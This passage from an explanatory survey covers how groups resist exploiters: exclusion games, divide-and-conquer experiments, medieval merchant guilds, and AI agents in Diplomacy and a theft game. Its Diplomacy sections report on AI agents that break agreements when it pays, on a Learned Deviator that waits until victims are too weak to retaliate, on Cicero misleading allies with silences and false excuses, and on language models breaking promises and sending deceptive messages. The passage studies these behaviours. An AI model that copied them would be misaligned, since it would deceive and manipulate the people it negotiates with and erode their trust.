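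Excluders can therefore spread when they are rare, without relatedness, reputation or repeated meetings. If expulsion always succeeds, they spread whenever expelling a defector costs less than (r − 1)c/(n − 1), where r is the factor by which the pool grows, c is the contribution and n is the group size. This threshold is 0.5 in this example and would be 0.22 in a group of ten, because there are more defectors to remove.

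Cooperators who leave the expelling to others still free-ride on the excluders. In a group with four contributors and one defector, a pool of 12 gives each of the five members 2.4, or each of the four contributors 3 if an excluder removes the defector. The excluder then gains 0.57 after its costs, while the other contributors gain 0.6. But cooperators are sometimes in a group with no excluder, where a defector takes a share of the payout. The two effects balance when about 63% of the population are excluders, as long as stray defectors keep appearing. Defectors could return only if that share fell below about 4.5%. In preliminary simulations, also expelling the cooperators who don't expel others brought no further advantage.

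These results depend on detection taking little from an excluder's payoff. If monitoring the others lowers that payoff, plain cooperators do better than excluders, and cooperation based on exclusion is no longer stable. An excluder also has to be able to remove several defectors at once. If it could expel only one of the four, its payoff would be −0.28, and exclusion could not start in a population of defectors. Sasaki and Uchida also think conditional cooperators able to detect ostracism would probably evolve, which would make free-riders harder to find and reduce the payoff from excluding them.

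In the five-boat fishery, expelling the exploiter would leave a sustainable catch of 50 for four boats, or 12.5 each instead of their previous 7.5. If expulsion cost one victim 4 fish a round, the same as the fine in the earlier example, that victim would gain 1 fish a round by acting alone, whereas with the fine it would have lost 1.5.

The same arithmetic makes exclusion dangerous. Expelling a contributor from a public goods game gains the others nothing, because the contribution leaves with the member. But boats in a fishery only take from the shared stock, so expelling any boat leaves more for the rest. Four honest boats that expelled an equally honest fifth would raise their own catch from 10 to 12.5. A manipulator who wanted to get rid of an honest critic could therefore offer the others a larger catch for believing the accusation.

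## A game in which a leader divides those who could resist

A member uses divide-and-conquer when it takes from some members and offers others a share to keep them from resisting. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studied this with a game between a ruler and citizens who can restrain the ruler only if they act together. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui later tested the game on students in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), using the payoffs below, listed in the order leader, A, B.

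| | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader exploits nobody** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Leader exploits both** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Leader exploits A and shares with B** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

The leader moves first and can also exploit B and share with A. A victim loses 6 units, but the leader gains only 3 because exploitation destroys the other half. When the leader divides A and B, it gives 1 of those 3 units to the favoured member. A member who resists loses 1 unit whether or not resistance works, and it works only if both resist.

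### Why the favoured member stays out

Exploiting both members is risky for the leader because it gives them the same reason to resist. Each member gets 7 if both resist, 1 if it resists alone, and 2 if it does nothing. Resisting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other will join is above one in six. In the first ten rounds of the experiment, leaders who exploited both members met joint resistance 69% of the time. After that, more than 95% of exploitation was divide-and-conquer.

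If the leader exploits only A, then B gets 9 by staying out, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by resisting with A. A selfish B therefore stays out whatever A does. A can work this out, so it doesn't resist either, and a promise of help from B would not be credible.

In a single round, B would not help A even without a bribe. If the leader kept all 3 units, B would have 8 by staying out and 7 by helping. The bribe matters more when the same people meet again, because B then has to consider that it might be the next victim.

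### How repetition can protect the victim

In Weingast's solution, A and B each resist any exploitation, including exploitation of the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever fails to resist, neither resists again, and the leader exploits them both from then on.

Suppose the leader exploits A, and A resists. If B joins in, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the leader stops. If B stays out, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, a payment of 1 in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. B should therefore resist if

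7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/4. The leader can foresee the resistance and does better to exploit nobody.

Without the bribe, the threshold would be 1/7. If the leader gave B all 3 units it gained from A, the threshold would rise to 0.4, but the leader would be no better off than if it had left A alone. A bribe therefore can't stop a patient B from resisting if B believes it will be exploited after staying out.

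B may have no reason to believe this. The repeated game has another equilibrium, in which the leader exploits A in every round and neither A nor B resists. B then collects 9 each round, compared with 8 if the leader exploited nobody. Suppose B could end all exploitation by helping A once. At a discount factor of 0.9, B should help only if it sees at least a 17% chance of otherwise becoming a permanent victim. A leader can therefore keep B from resisting by convincing it that it won't be exploited later.

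### How repetition can protect the leader

Cason and Mui point out that the leader can also base its actions on what happened before. For example, it might keep exploiting A as long as B stays out. If B helps A, the leader makes B its next victim and offers A the bribe. It stops only if A then helps B in return.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a B that stays out collects 9 a round forever, worth 90. If B helps A and A later returns the help, B gets 7 in each of the first two rounds and 8 in every later round, worth about 78. If A takes the bribe instead, B gets 7, then 1 for resisting alone, then 2 in every later round, worth about 24. So B loses about 12 units by helping A if A is loyal, and about 66 if A isn't.

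A selfish B would never take this risk, but some people dislike seeing a leader exploit others so much that they would give up money to prevent it. Even they need some assurance that the victim will resist too. If stopping the leader were worth 3 extra units to B in a single round, B would resist when it thought A was at least 50% likely to do so. Under the threat of retaliation, B also has to judge whether A would help if B were the victim. B can learn little about this from A's resistance as a victim, because a selfish victim also wants the exploitation to stop.

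In Weingast's equilibrium, exploitation never happens. If the leader instead retaliates against favoured members who resist, exploitation should happen at the start, and resistance should be most common in the early rounds, while members are still finding out whom they can trust. By the later rounds, either the leader should have stopped exploiting members or its victims should have stopped resisting.

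### Testing the game on students

Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Leaders kept that role throughout, and everybody saw all the choices at the end of each round. The instructions used neutral terms, so the leader was called "Person 1" and picked an "earnings square".

Some groups of three stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In a third treatment, the experimenters rolled an eight-sided die after every round and broke up the groups when it came up 8. This gives a discount factor of 0.875, well above the 1/4 that Weingast's equilibrium requires. Cason and Mui compared these groups with 144 other students from earlier sessions, who got new partners every round.

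In half the treatments, A and B could each send the other a private message after the leader had chosen. The message could only state whether the sender intended to resist, and it was not binding. Leaders knew about the messages but couldn't read them. The table gives average rates from round 21 onwards. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both A and B resisted.

| How long groups stayed together | Exploitation, no messages | Exploitation, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
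|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repeating the game with the same group, without messages, helped only modestly. The effect on exploitation was statistically clear only in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, and even there leaders exploited someone two thirds of the time. Messages reduced exploitation by about as much among people who would never knowingly meet again.

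The payoffs help explain why leaders kept attempting exploitation. A leader who tries to divide A and B gets 8 if the attempt succeeds and nothing if both resist, compared with 6 for exploiting nobody. In a single round, exploitation therefore earns more on average if joint resistance occurs less than 25% of the time. Joint resistance was well below 25% in every treatment without messages. With messages and groups of random length, it averaged just above 25%, so exploitation no longer earned more on average, but leaders still attempted it about half the time.

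The averages don't show how widely sessions differed. In the 50-round treatment with messages, joint resistance reached 89% in one of the six sessions and averaged 9% in the other five. The resistance figures also understate how well resistance works. When a group resists successfully and its leader stops, that group drops out of the calculation, so groups that have given up make up a larger share of those still counted.

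As the retaliation theory predicts, resistance was more common early on. In groups that could exchange messages and played for a random number of rounds, members jointly resisted 33% of attempts in the first three rounds and 16% in later rounds.

### Retaliation against members who helped

Leaders often turned on favoured members who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at groups that played eight rounds and in which the leader exploited somebody at least six times. In nine of these groups, only the favoured member had resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader made that member the next victim. In another 13 groups, both members had resisted in the first round, and in ten of those the leader turned on the favoured member, who had helped the victim.

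These counts leave out the leaders who gave up, so they make helping look more dangerous than it was. Across all the treatments with repetition, resistance by the favoured member more than doubled both the odds that the leader would switch victims and the odds that the leader would stop exploiting members altogether. Resistance by the victim had no clear effect on either outcome.

A leader seems to learn little from the victim's protests, since any victim would want to resist. If the favoured member helps the victim, the leader can see that the bribe has failed. Helping the victim was risky, but a favoured member resisted at some point in 26 of the 30 eight-round groups in which the leader tried divide-and-conquer and later stopped exploiting anyone.

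### Hiding who resisted

To test whether fear of retaliation kept favoured members from resisting, Cason and Mui shuffled the labels A and B every round in six of the eight-round sessions. The same three people stayed together, but the leader could no longer tell which of the other two had resisted before. Favoured members resisted 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when labels were fixed, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. This was more than private messages achieved in groups that also stayed together for eight rounds, and it left exploitation almost exactly at the point where it stops being profitable for leaders.

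Shuffling the labels also kept the leader from recognising its ally as well as its victim, which makes the result harder to interpret. With fixed labels, a loyal favoured member could hope to collect 9 every round, but with shuffled labels it had an even chance of being the next victim, so continued exploitation was worth only 5.5 a round to it on average.

Ending the exploitation would raise the favoured member's payoff to 8 units per round. Helping once costs 2 units if the victim also resists, so even a selfish favoured member could recover the loss in one round without exploitation. Some of the extra resistance may therefore have come from distrust of the bribe rather than reduced fear of revenge. A treatment that hid only who had resisted, while letting the leader keep the same ally, could separate the two effects.

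Either explanation is useful to a group that wants to resist. Anonymity protects those who help and prevents the leader from rewarding loyalty, but it requires someone other than the leader to control the records.

### What private messages add

The favoured member's message mattered more than the victim's. In the four treatments with messages, the students resisted together in 59% of cases where both had said they would, 19% where only the favoured member had, and 2% where only the victim had. Victims said they would resist about 73% of the time, and favoured members about 32%.

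These messages were informative even though lying carried no penalty. A selfish favoured member gets 9 whether or not the victim resists alone, so it has nothing to gain from a false promise. If it intends to stay out, it can say so, which spares the victim a hopeless attempt. Lone resistance fell from 28–42% of cases without messages to 22–29% with them.

A favoured member who secretly worked for the leader would have different incentives. It could promise to resist and then not do so, so that the victim would suffer the loss from a failed attempt and trust the next promise less. The experiment gave favoured members no reward for doing this.

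Messages also need to stay private. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) found that in single encounters, messages raised the share of leaders' choices that spared everyone from 7% to between 25% and 37%. But when leaders could read the messages, members changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to exploit.

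Letting players write in their own words makes a much larger difference. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when free-form messages replaced simple statements of intent. At that rate, a leader who tried to divide the others would earn about 3.4 on average instead of 6.

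This effect came mostly from being able to write freely, and less from having several chances to state an intention. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while favoured members more often proposed giving in. A victim who can explain their reasoning may be able to convince the other member that both will suffer unless they help each other, which they can't do by only stating "I will resist".

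The basic findings seem to hold when a small group makes each decision instead of one person. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), rates of exploitation and resistance were the same for groups as for individuals, and communication again helped to deter leaders.

Leaders who understand this have a reason to read their subordinates' messages or keep people from meeting. In their 2012 paper, Cason and Mui mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to verify their real names, and employers who monitor staff e-mail for union activity. They also suggest that rulers may fear even clubs with no political purpose, because people who meet regularly learn which of their neighbours would help them.

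### Why medieval merchants needed a guild

Weingast, Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom argued in 1994 that medieval merchants faced a similar problem when trading abroad. A ruler could promise to protect foreign merchants and then rob some of them, or let others rob them, while treating the rest well. The victims could refuse to return, but the ruler would still collect taxes from everyone else. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif (2006) uses the model to explain why boycotts by the victims alone were too weak.

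Suppose that trade with x merchants is worth 200x − x² a year. Its value peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants, and adding or losing one merchant at that point barely changes it. The ruler collects 10% of the value of trade in tax, spends 5% of it on protection, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The ruler saves 5 by failing to protect one merchant's goods, which are worth 100.

If that merchant never comes back, trade falls by only 1 and the ruler's net income by 0.05 a year. Those future losses are worth 0.45 today, so the ruler gains by cheating. If two friends also stay away, the loss rises to about 4, which is still less than the 5 gained by cheating. In this small market, four absent merchants would deter the ruler. But Greif proves that if each merchant is a negligible part of the market, a boycott by the victims and a limited number of acquaintances can't protect trade at its most valuable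 level.

A merchant guild could organise a boycott by collecting complaints, deciding whether the ruler had broken its promise, and announcing an embargo to all its members. A boycott by all 100 merchants would cost the ruler 500 a year, which has a present value of 4,500. Even if the guild noticed the abuse of a single merchant only one time in a hundred, the ruler's expected loss would be 45, far more than the 5 it saves through the abuse.

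An announcement alone may not keep merchants away. As they leave, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler. The first merchant to break a complete embargo would bring trade worth 199, so the ruler would have strong reason to offer good terms and keep its word. In the example, the ruler could credibly promise fair treatment to as many as 94 merchants, because each would be valuable enough that the threat of losing that merchant alone would restrain the ruler. The ruler would then lose less than 1% of its income.

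The guild therefore also had to stop its own members from breaking the embargo. Many guilds controlled valuable trading rights in their home towns and could take them away. Flemish rules from 1240 expelled any merchant who defied the guild's decisions. They also fined anyone who ignored the expulsion, which punished second-order free-riders, the people who don't help enforce a punishment.

Greif illustrates the need for discipline with the history of German merchants in Bruges. In 1280, they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town to protest abuses. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges ignored it when dealing with the Germans, but respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were better organised. The Germans' association in Bruges had no power over merchants in Germany, who could have broken an embargo.

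The German towns gradually acquired that power. In 1284 they imposed an embargo on Norway, and when merchants from Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut them out of all German trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309, the Germans boycotted Bruges without help from other foreigners and won. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member of the Hansa, the league of German trading towns. Members who broke the embargo faced permanent exclusion. Cologne refused the offer, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

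### Did guilds need to threaten their own members?

The history of expulsions gives this account only limited support. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, point out that the Hansa almost never expelled embargo breakers. Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the league for 74 years. A threat can work without being carried out, as in the public goods experiments where contributions rose before anyone had paid a fine, but Bremen's success must have made the threat of expulsion less frightening.

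Von der Fehr and Harbord propose that demands for compensation kept merchants from breaking embargoes. If a ruler can end an embargo by compensating the merchants who were cheated, the ruler can quickly recover all the lost trade. The ruler may then prefer to rob anyone who breaks the embargo and pay the guild to end it. Merchants who expect this will stay away without any threat from the guild.

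Their model works only if the ruler gains enough from full trade to make settling worthwhile and the guild leaves embargo breakers unprotected. The first condition holds if protection costs a fixed share of the value of trade, as it does in Greif's model. There is good evidence that guilds demanded compensation. After the ruler of Tabriz in Persia seized the goods of Genoese merchants in 1340, Genoa imposed an embargo and lifted it only when he promised to repay them. The two explanations are compatible, since a guild could demand compensation and still threaten disloyal members.

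Other historians doubt that guilds served the common good at all. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guild members and political elites worked together to take a larger share of the economy at everyone else's expense. In the game, the guild would then be the favoured member, and the customers and traders outside it would be the victims. Greif accepts that this happened later, when the Hansa used its power to crush competitors, so the discipline that lets a coalition resist exploitation can also help it exploit others.

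### How a leader differs from a manipulative peer

The leader in Weingast's game has powers that an ordinary member lacks. It moves first, chooses its victim, sees who resisted, and can never become a victim. The same player also keeps the role throughout, so A and B always know who is exploiting them. The leader's position resembles that of the king in Borah's simulations.

A manipulative peer has less power than a leader but is harder to find, which affects both remedies that worked in the laboratory, anonymity and gossip. Hiding everyone's identity protects resisters from a leader, but in a fishery it would also hide the boat that takes too much. Gossip is useless if nobody knows whom it is about. A group of peers would need to publish each member's catch by name while keeping complaints and votes anonymous.

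A and B can easily exclude the leader from their private messages, but a group that hasn't yet identified its exploiter may include that member in its planning. The exploiter can then learn who intends to resist and approach those members first with bribes or threats.

Peers have one advantage because they may not need everyone's help. In Weingast's game, resistance fails unless both members join, so the leader has to buy off only one. In general, if n members could resist and the quorum is q, an exploiter has to buy off n − q + 1 of them to prevent resistance.

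In the five-boat fishery, if all four of the other boats had to act together to stop the exploiter, it could protect itself by bribing one of them with 3 fish a round. If any two could stop it, it would have to bribe three, leaving it with 11 of its 20 fish, only 1 more than it would get by fishing honestly. A low quorum therefore makes bribery less profitable, but it also lets a manipulator turn the group's sanctions on an honest member with fewer allies.

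## Agents that break agreements in the game Diplomacy

When victims promise each other to resist, as in Cason and Mui's experiments, each depends on the other to keep the promise. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of what happens when AI agents can break their agreements in the board game Diplomacy. The agents were neural networks that exchanged formal contracts and did not use language models. Diplomacy players compete for territory, with no shared resource to preserve, and only one can win. Cooperation is therefore probably harder to sustain than in a fishery, where everyone gains if the fish stock survives.

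### The game and its contracts

Each of the seven players controls armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Every turn, the players negotiate, then reveal their moves at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a player often needs help to gain ground. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit and a blue unit that both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a second red unit supports the first, red gets in. Another player's unit can also provide this support, which makes allies valuable, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

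Kramár and colleagues gave their agents two ways to make contracts, each covering only the next turn. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace, and it takes effect if both players propose it. A player breaks the peace if it tries to move into a province the other occupies, if it enters or holds a supply centre the other owns, or if it helps another unit do either. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists every move both players will make. Each player proposes one contract to each of the others, then picks one from those it has proposed or received. A contract takes effect only if both players pick it, and any move they make that isn't in it is a breach.

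To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times and estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. With the detailed contracts, it looks for the one with the largest product of the two players' gains in their chances of winning. Suppose two players each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 20% and 15% has a product of 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 17% has 3 × 3 = 9. The agent prefers the second contract, which the other player is also more likely to accept.

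In the first experiments, agents had to keep their contracts. With detailed contracts, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as those that did not. With peace contracts, they won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew as more of the players could negotiate.

### How the deviators decide

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts like any other negotiator, then chooses its moves as if it had agreed to none. It doesn't look for chances to cheat, and some of its moves happen to respect the contract. Even so, it won significantly more often than agents that kept their contracts, presumably because a contract restricted its partners' moves but not its own.

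A Conditional Deviator takes advantage of its partner's honesty. Once it has a contract, it goes through three steps:

1. It simulates the next turn on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract.
2. It estimates its chance of winning with the best move it can find, and with the best move that respects all its contracts.
3. It breaks the contract if the first estimate is higher.

Suppose an agent playing France has agreed to peace with Germany. If its best peaceful move gives it an 18% chance of winning and attacking an undefended Munich gives it 19%, it attacks. Even a tiny gain is enough, because the agent doesn't consider how Germany will treat it in later turns.

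Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts. This result seems to be the basis for the paper's statement that deviators with simple algorithms win almost three times as often as honest peers. A lone agent that won three times as often as each of the other six would win a third of all games. Deviators can do this well because their victims treat every contract as binding and never react to a betrayal, so they will sign a new contract with a player that attacked them the turn before.

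### Agents that respond to a breach

Kramár and colleagues tested two defensive agents that behave like ordinary negotiators until a player breaks a contract with them. A Binary Negotiator then refuses all deals with that player for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the violator lose, from then on choosing the move that maximises its own chance of winning minus the violator's.

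For example, one move might leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the violator with 25%, while another leaves them with 17% and 12%. The agent picks the second move, giving up 3 percentage points to lower the violator's chance by 13. The other five players together gain 16 points without sacrificing any of their own chances, which is another example of the second-order free-rider problem.

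In each game, between one and six players were Conditional Deviators and the rest were defensive agents of one type. Binary Negotiators, which refuse further deals with a deviator, greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, although deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. Once sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, which takes four of the seven players, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

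The sanctioning agents do not coordinate their resistance. Each responds only to breaches of its own contracts, so a deviator faces resistance from several agents only if it has cheated several. An exploiter that cheated one player and kept its word to the other five would face resistance only from the player it cheated, much as in a divide-and-conquer strategy.

### A deviator that waits

Conditional Deviators make enemies early because they cheat for the smallest gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate is below another. Retaliation counts as a small danger if none of the agent's contract partners is strong, or if one partner is far ahead of the remaining players, because that partner would want to hold the agent back anyway. Once both conditions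 hold, the agent behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in over 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents, to find the most successful pair. The best Learned Deviators honoured 99.8% of their peace contracts and 99.7% of their detailed contracts. On average, they first broke a peace contract in turn 82, and the games lasted 101 turns. They won 53% of the games in which they broke a contract, probably in large part because they waited until they were already strong.

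Over all games, the Learned Deviator won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent when the contracts were peace contracts, and 1.0% more often when they were detailed ones. If every game has a winner, the larger lead means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Even this may overstate the benefit of cheating, because the researchers picked the best of many settings, and in 40,000 games an agent no better than the other six would lead by 1.4% or more about one time in six by chance.

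The threat of retaliation made the Learned Deviator almost entirely honest, even though its only goal was to win. But the threat could not protect players who were too weak to retaliate, and the agent waited for such players before breaking an agreement.

### Why sanctioning can erode

While nobody breaks a contract, sanctioning agents play exactly like ordinary negotiators, so being ready to punish does not put them at a disadvantage. But if agents can change their strategies, some sanctioning agents may start breaking contracts themselves. As more agents do this, punishing them does more harm to the remaining sanctioning agents' own results, and those agents may then stop punishing.

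Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only near an equilibrium, so an agent could still gain a little by changing its strategy. In simpler repeated games, cooperation can be fully stable. The researchers suggest having the same agents play many games together or adding a reputation system, so that a breach at the end of one game has consequences in the next. The main experiments don't show how quickly cooperation would erode, because the agents' neural networks were fixed and only the Learned Deviator's two thresholds were tuned.

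### When the victim cannot see a breach

A defensive agent in these experiments recognises a breach by comparing a player's moves, which everyone can see, with the moves the contract allows. This takes no judgement, so the agent never accuses an honest partner or overlooks a violation. Agreements in ordinary language are much vaguer, and a player can do harm without breaking one.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a planning program and negotiates in English. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Its messages generally had to match its plans. If it planned to attack a player, a filter rejected the honest messages as strategically harmful, so Cicero stayed silent. After a move that an ally would resent, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's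 message in time. Players often accepted the excuse and continued to cooperate. A Sanctioning Agent would not have reacted, because staying silent did not break a contract.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that a machine was playing. Cicero won 20 of them. A program compared players' stated moves with their actual ones and found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the breaches the program flagged were real. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of each other's, perhaps partly because of Cicero's silences. If they had punished players on suspicion, they would have punished Cicero more often, although it seems to have kept more of its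 explicit commitments than they did.

People were also poor at detecting each other's lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients recognised five of these. Flagging messages at random at the same rate would have caught about three. People lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of messages compared with 2% to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to players believing that Cicero doesn't hold grudges, which fits the 2022 finding that the prospect of retaliation encourages honesty.

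*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects some lies before anyone moves by looking for offers that are too good to be true. It estimates how much the recipient would gain if the sender kept its word, how much the recipient would lose if the sender didn't, and how much the sender would gain by cheating, then combines these estimates with the wording of the message. Among 1,000 messages between people, 80 of them lies, the program caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, caught 44 lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. A group that punishes suspected liars for the rest of the game would do better with the first program, even though it missed about three quarters of the lies.

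### Promises between language models

Later results cast doubt on how much agents gain from negotiating in ordinary language. The 2024 study of Cicero also included 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In these games, the most useful form of communication gained an agent only about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that allowing negotiation in Diplomacy often had counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's o1. The large gains in the 2022 experiments came from precise contracts that agents had to keep.

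In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models broke promises in the full game. Each model played France in eight games, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's next moves matched its promises. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The table shows the share of each type of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Staying neutral | Defence | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
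|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises that restrict them least. But many of the broken promises may be mistakes. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models often got support orders wrong, and promises of support were among those they broke most. Sanctioning agents that punish every breach for the rest of the game would soon be fighting most of their partners.

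Newer models also deceive when they negotiate. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a game similar to Risk where deals are not binding. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations but kept 78% of its agreements, while human players kept 65%. Like Cicero, it could mislead others without breaking a deal. Prompting agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, even though their opponents could retaliate. Prompting them to bargain harder, or to ask for more support, raised it almost as much, to 30.9%.

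How often a model breaks its commitments depends heavily on the game, so its record in one game is a poor guide to whether it will keep a promise in another. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), every model broke almost none of its commitments in some games and almost all of them in others. Where breaches were most common, the models had described over 90% of them beforehand in their private plans, so these were not mistakes.

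Some evidence suggests that language models forgive quickly, though Duffy and colleagues didn't measure whether victims retaliated. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a demonstration in which an agent retaliated after a staged betrayal, then cooperated again in the next round, when its opponent backed down. Duffy and colleagues also set up a Diplomacy position in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over in one phase of negotiation. Apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The other players were all copies of Mistral-Small, so other models might be harder to win over.

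If a partner forgives this quickly, a manipulator can betray it, apologise and do it again. A partner that keeps count of betrayals is harder to exploit. According to Zijlstra, Cicero's excuse about the missed message worked well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

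## Learning to stop a pair of thieves in the Junior High Game

Researchers wrote the rule that the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy followed, and each agent punished only the players that had cheated it. *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall, 2026) tests whether self-interested agents can learn to work together to resist two thieves that rob everyone except each other. All the agents follow hand-written procedures rather than using a language model, and an evolutionary program searches for good values for the procedures' few dozen adjustable settings.

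### Keeping, giving and stealing

The test uses the Junior High Game from *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024). The game has no shared resource to deplete, so players exploit others by stealing from them directly. In each round, players choose how many tokens to keep, give to others, or use to steal. Everyone tries to become as popular as possible. Popularity is a player's wealth and also their power, because a popular player's tokens have more effect.

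With the values that Skaggs and colleagues used, 80% of a player's popularity carries over to the next round, and the rest of its new popularity depends on how everyone uses their tokens. If all players start a round with a popularity of 100, a player that keeps all its tokens adds 19 and ends at 99. A player that gives them all away adds 26 to the popularity of others, so players that give everything and get as much back rise to 106. A player that uses all its tokens to steal takes 32 from an undefended victim and rises to 112.

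These small differences add up over a 30-round game. A player that always keeps its tokens falls to 74, while a group in which everyone always gives would reach about 570.

Kept tokens also protect a player from theft. If the victim's defence is at least as strong as the combined attack, the attackers get nothing, and any who used all their tokens on the attack lose 20% of their popularity. If the attack is stronger, the share of it that gets through is 1 − defence/attack.

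Players can see everyone's popularity and a running measure of how much each player has helped or harmed each of the others, so the thieves are easy to identify after a few attacks. The experiment mainly tests how the other players respond.

### How two thieves can ruin eight other players

In the first round, a thief keeps all its tokens, which protects it and identifies it to the other thief. In every later round, it spends all its tokens on stealing from the weakest non-thief that still has some popularity. Both thieves follow this rule, so they can attack the same victim without exchanging messages.

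Suppose the other eight players give all their tokens to each other and ignore the thieves. If everyone has 100, the first attack leaves the victim with 42 instead of 106 and raises each thief to 112. The second attack reduces the victim to zero, even though the other seven are still giving it tokens. The thieves, now stronger, then attack the next victim.

But the thieves are vulnerable while they attack, because they keep no tokens for defence. Four players with 100 each could wipe out a thief by stealing from it for one round. Each would end the round with 112, more than they could get by trading. Fining someone in the public goods experiments always cost the punisher something, whereas a successful attack on a thief leaves the attackers with more tokens, so the second-order free-rider problem is much weaker here.

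Skaggs and colleagues showed that joint resistance can work. They hand-picked settings that made agents retaliate against anyone who attacked their friends. Eight of these agents finished with an average popularity of 262, and the two thieves with 13. But the agents lost their ability to resist thieves when an evolutionary program started from these settings and selected agents for individual success. Even those that had faced thieves during evolution finished at 20, compared with 125 for the thieves.

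Skaggs and colleagues conclude that selecting for individual success makes agents less likely to attack others. One likely reason is that agents quick to attack may also start feuds with honest players.

### Defending alone

Agents that evolve from random settings in games with thieves find a simpler defence: keeping about 90% of their tokens. In Kretchmer and Crandall's tests, these agents neutralised 99% of the thieves, meaning the thieves finished with a popularity below 5. But the agents finished with a popularity of only 72, about the same as a player that keeps everything and never gets robbed.

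Hoarding counts as resistance because it keeps the thieves from gaining popularity. A thief whose attacks all fail loses 20% of its popularity each round and drops below 5 after 14 failed attacks. Agents can hoard without trusting anyone or waiting for a quorum. But hoarding also keeps the group's popularity low, because tokens that a player keeps can't help anyone grow. If the agents had started trading fully once the thieves were harmless, they could have more than doubled their popularity by the end.

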